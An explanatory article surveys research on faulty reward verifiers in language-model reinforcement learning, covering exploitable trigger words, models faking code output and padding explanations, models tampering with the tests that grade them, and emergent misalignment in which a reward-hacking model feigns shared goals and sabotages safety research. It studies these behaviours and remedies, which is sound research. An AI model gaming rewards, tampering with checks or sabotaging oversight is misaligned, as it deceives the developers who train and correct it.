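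The formula reverses this order once the policy is right more than half the time, making false negatives more harmful than false positives. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of GSM8K by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false negatives did more damage. The formula might explain this result, since many models already solve most GSM8K problems before this kind of training.

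Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, even though *J* was still 0.4.

### Errors that cluster within a group

Averaging over a group should cancel some of a verifier's errors if the errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) tested whether they are for GRPO, the group-based training method described at the start. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote eight solutions to each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and rule-based verifiers marked them. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, eight verdicts with that correlation are equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53),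 or about 1.7, independent ones.

Errors clustered strongly for answers with square roots or symbolic expressions, and hardly at all for answers with units. Part of this clustering may come from how hard the problems are, because a verifier that errs only by rejecting right answers can't make a mistake on a problem that the policy never solves.

Clustered errors can do less harm than scattered ones. If the verifier rejects all eight correct solutions to a problem, the policy only loses a chance to learn. If it rejects just one of the eight, that solution gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others get +0.4, so training discourages a correct solution. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

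### Errors the policy can trigger

The simple model also assumes that the verifier treats all wrong trajectories alike. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They built specific faults into the verifier and trained models to add and subtract decimals, so that a program could always compute the true reward. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums.

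| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
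| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo3-7B finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. The word triggers did far more damage. With "Certainly", the policy began its responses with the word, then did mostly sound arithmetic. Once nearly every response earned a reward, the advantages vanished and learning stopped. With "python", the policy wrote text that looked like code and made up the output, since nothing ran the code. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

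*J* can't explain this collapse. The "python" verifier accepts every right answer, so *b* is zero and *J* can't fall below zero. Under the simple model, learning would stall at worst. But a response with the trigger always earns a reward, while one without it earns a reward only if it gets the sum right. Training therefore favours the trigger and any bad habits that come with it.

A verifier's error rate before training is a poor predictor of this danger. If 1% of a policy's wrong responses contain the trigger, the false-positive rate is 1%, and the verifier would look nearly perfect in an audit. If training then spreads the trigger to every response, the rate rises to 100%. A verifier that randomly accepts half of all wrong answers would look much worse in the audit, but its rate stays at 50% because the policy cannot raise it.

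Whether a trigger spreads depends on how the policy behaves before training. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained policy used it and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average, judged by advantages calculated from the true rewards. Four examples for OLMo3-7B show the pattern.

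| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Average true advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the policy ended up repeating them instead of answering. "Let me verify" was equally bad for accuracy but rarer, and it disappeared as the policy improved. A Qwen model already tuned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that fault did not affect it.

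Reducing a verifier's errors can even make the resulting policy less accurate. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially had fewer false positives than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced less accurate policies. The policies probably learned to answer too high or too low. Making the reward unreliable helped more. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

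False negatives can also follow a pattern, but a policy can learn to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that kept the language detector from classifying its responses as English. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a delay.

### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

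These experiments scored only the final answer. Arunkumar and colleagues found a task outside mathematics where a program can also score the reasons. In their task, a computer system follows a set of rules for allowing or blocking requests. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data. A program can go through all 124,416 possible combinations and find the smallest sets of features that determine each decision.

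The model explains a decision by citing features. The explanation's true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of necessary features cited), minus penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision. In one late example, the model cited eight features when only three were needed. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, which gives a score of about 0.55 before penalties.

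The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps against the exact score and against seven degraded verifiers. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterward |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |
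| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model read the explanation | 0.865 |

The usual outcome reward, which checks only the decision, taught the model almost nothing. Nearly every response already had the right decision, so all eight responses in a group got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. A task with harder decisions would have given the model something to learn, but the reward still wouldn't have depended on the model's reasons. In a test before training, checking only the decision was no better than chance at picking the better of two explanations.

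The model learned to cite more features than it needed when trained with verifiers that ignored precision. With the sufficiency check, the average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The verifier's score approached 1 while the true score fell.

Verifiers that relied on an outdated policy or confused similar features did little harm, because they still ranked most explanations correctly. The language model did no harm either, but its task was easy because it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program did the rest of the verification.

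Random misreading did about as much damage as checks the model could exploit. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one corrupts about 80% of the scores. Under an earlier version of the training code, which didn't limit the size of updates, performance collapsed to 0.083 with the same errors.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency check in ten runs with other software and models. The true score was lower than with exact rewards in every run, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. They couldn't explain the difference. The method also would not carry over directly to commonsense arguments, where no program can list the reasons that matter.

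### Policies that can alter their tests

A model that can edit files may also be able to change the tests used to grade it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the test or the problem. A separate check, kept out of training, shows which it did.

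Two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and ran the same reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. At their peak during training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80–90% of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

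Filtering solutions by test results can therefore pass a habit of cheating from one model to another. The habit also carried over to HumanEval. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model judged to be cheating rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. On HumanEval the models cheated in a different way, mostly by copying expected values from the visible tests into their programs.

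In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models access to the code that marked their solutions to programming problems. Both tried to cheat from the start, but their early attempts failed and they went back to solving the problems. They solved few, and after about 25 steps they returned to cheating with a method that worked.

On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B still returned to cheating. Both models returned to cheating sooner when there was a limit on how many correct solutions could count towards each update. Models are therefore more likely to cheat when honest rewards are scarce, as they are on hard problems. Wu and Tang gave the models this access deliberately, and note that denying it is usually simpler than correcting the behaviour afterward.

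### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking In Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic uses in real training. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tasks. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, it cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety work. It also pretended to share its developers' goals in 50% of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases on another.

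The researchers supplied the information about cheating, so these rates don't measure how often a model would develop this behavior unaided. But the results show that a false positive can cause harm far beyond the task where it occurs.

The researchers reduced the wider misbehaviour by changing the training instructions so that cheating no longer broke the rules. This technique, called inoculation prompting, did not make the model cheat less on the tasks themselves. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a model can learn how to do something bad without becoming inclined to do it, as long as training keeps the two distinct. He expects the technique to work on more capable models, but not fully on sufficiently advanced ones.

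### Remedies for different kinds of error

If a developer knows the rates of random errors, a formula can correct for them. Replacing each reward *r* with

(*r* − *a*) / *J*

makes its expected value equal to the true reward. When *J* is small, the division also magnifies chance variation. And since the training recipe rescales rewards within each group, which would cancel the correction, developers have to apply it after that step. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction, which needs only the false-negative rate, raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected certain formats. It failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction on errors that a policy can exploit.

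Other remedies directly target errors in the feedback that a model can exploit. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a second reward, learned from demonstrations of the task, and tests it on the number puzzle from *Countdown-Code*. Wu and Tang looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that is stronger when the text is about taking shortcuts, and reduced the reward for responses in which that pattern was strong.

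| Remedy | Kind of error in the test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model rechecks rejected answers | Rules that reject right answers | 2.6 to 2.8 points gained for 6% more time per step | Gupta and Joshi |
| True verifier on some training steps | Near misses and trigger words | Every tenth step was enough to prevent most plateaus, but preventing collapse took every second step | Egashira and colleagues |
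| Removing cheats before fine-tuning | Tampering learned from examples | Almost no cheating, about 78% of puzzles solved | Khalifa and colleagues |
| Penalty for detected tampering | Tampering | Cheating below 20%, while honest solutions kept increasing | Khalifa and colleagues |
| Instructions that forbid tampering | Tampering | Cheating below 20%, but honest solutions fell to about 40%, or to zero with stricter wording | Khalifa and colleagues |
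| Lower reward for signs of shortcuts | Tampering by Phi-4-mini | Cheating cut from 99.9% to 24.9%, accuracy up from 1.2% to 12.0% | Gupta and Joshi |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | Tampering, with cheating in 10% of the demonstrations | Accuracy close to training on true rewards, with little cheating | *Right in the Right Way* |

Removing the cheating solutions beforehand worked best in the *Countdown-Code* experiments, but it requires a trusted check of every training solution. The penalty needs only a program that detects changed files. Neither method would catch a wrong solution that passes a weak test without tampering.

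When Egashira and colleagues occasionally used a true verifier in their experiments, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi, only seven studies have tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No remedy has yet worked against both random and exploitable errors.

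### Mostly Qwen, mostly mathematics

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters.

The choice of model can change the conclusion. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. *J* is zero for random rewards, so the policy should have learned nothing. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the memorisation of MATH questions described earlier, a strengthening of the model's existing tendency to reason in code, or something else.

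Which model family was more robust depended on the kind of faulty feedback. Llama-3.1-8B resisted the cheating that the Qwen models of similar size learned, but it collapsed at a level of random error that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. None of the controlled experiments described here trained a policy on commonsense questions.
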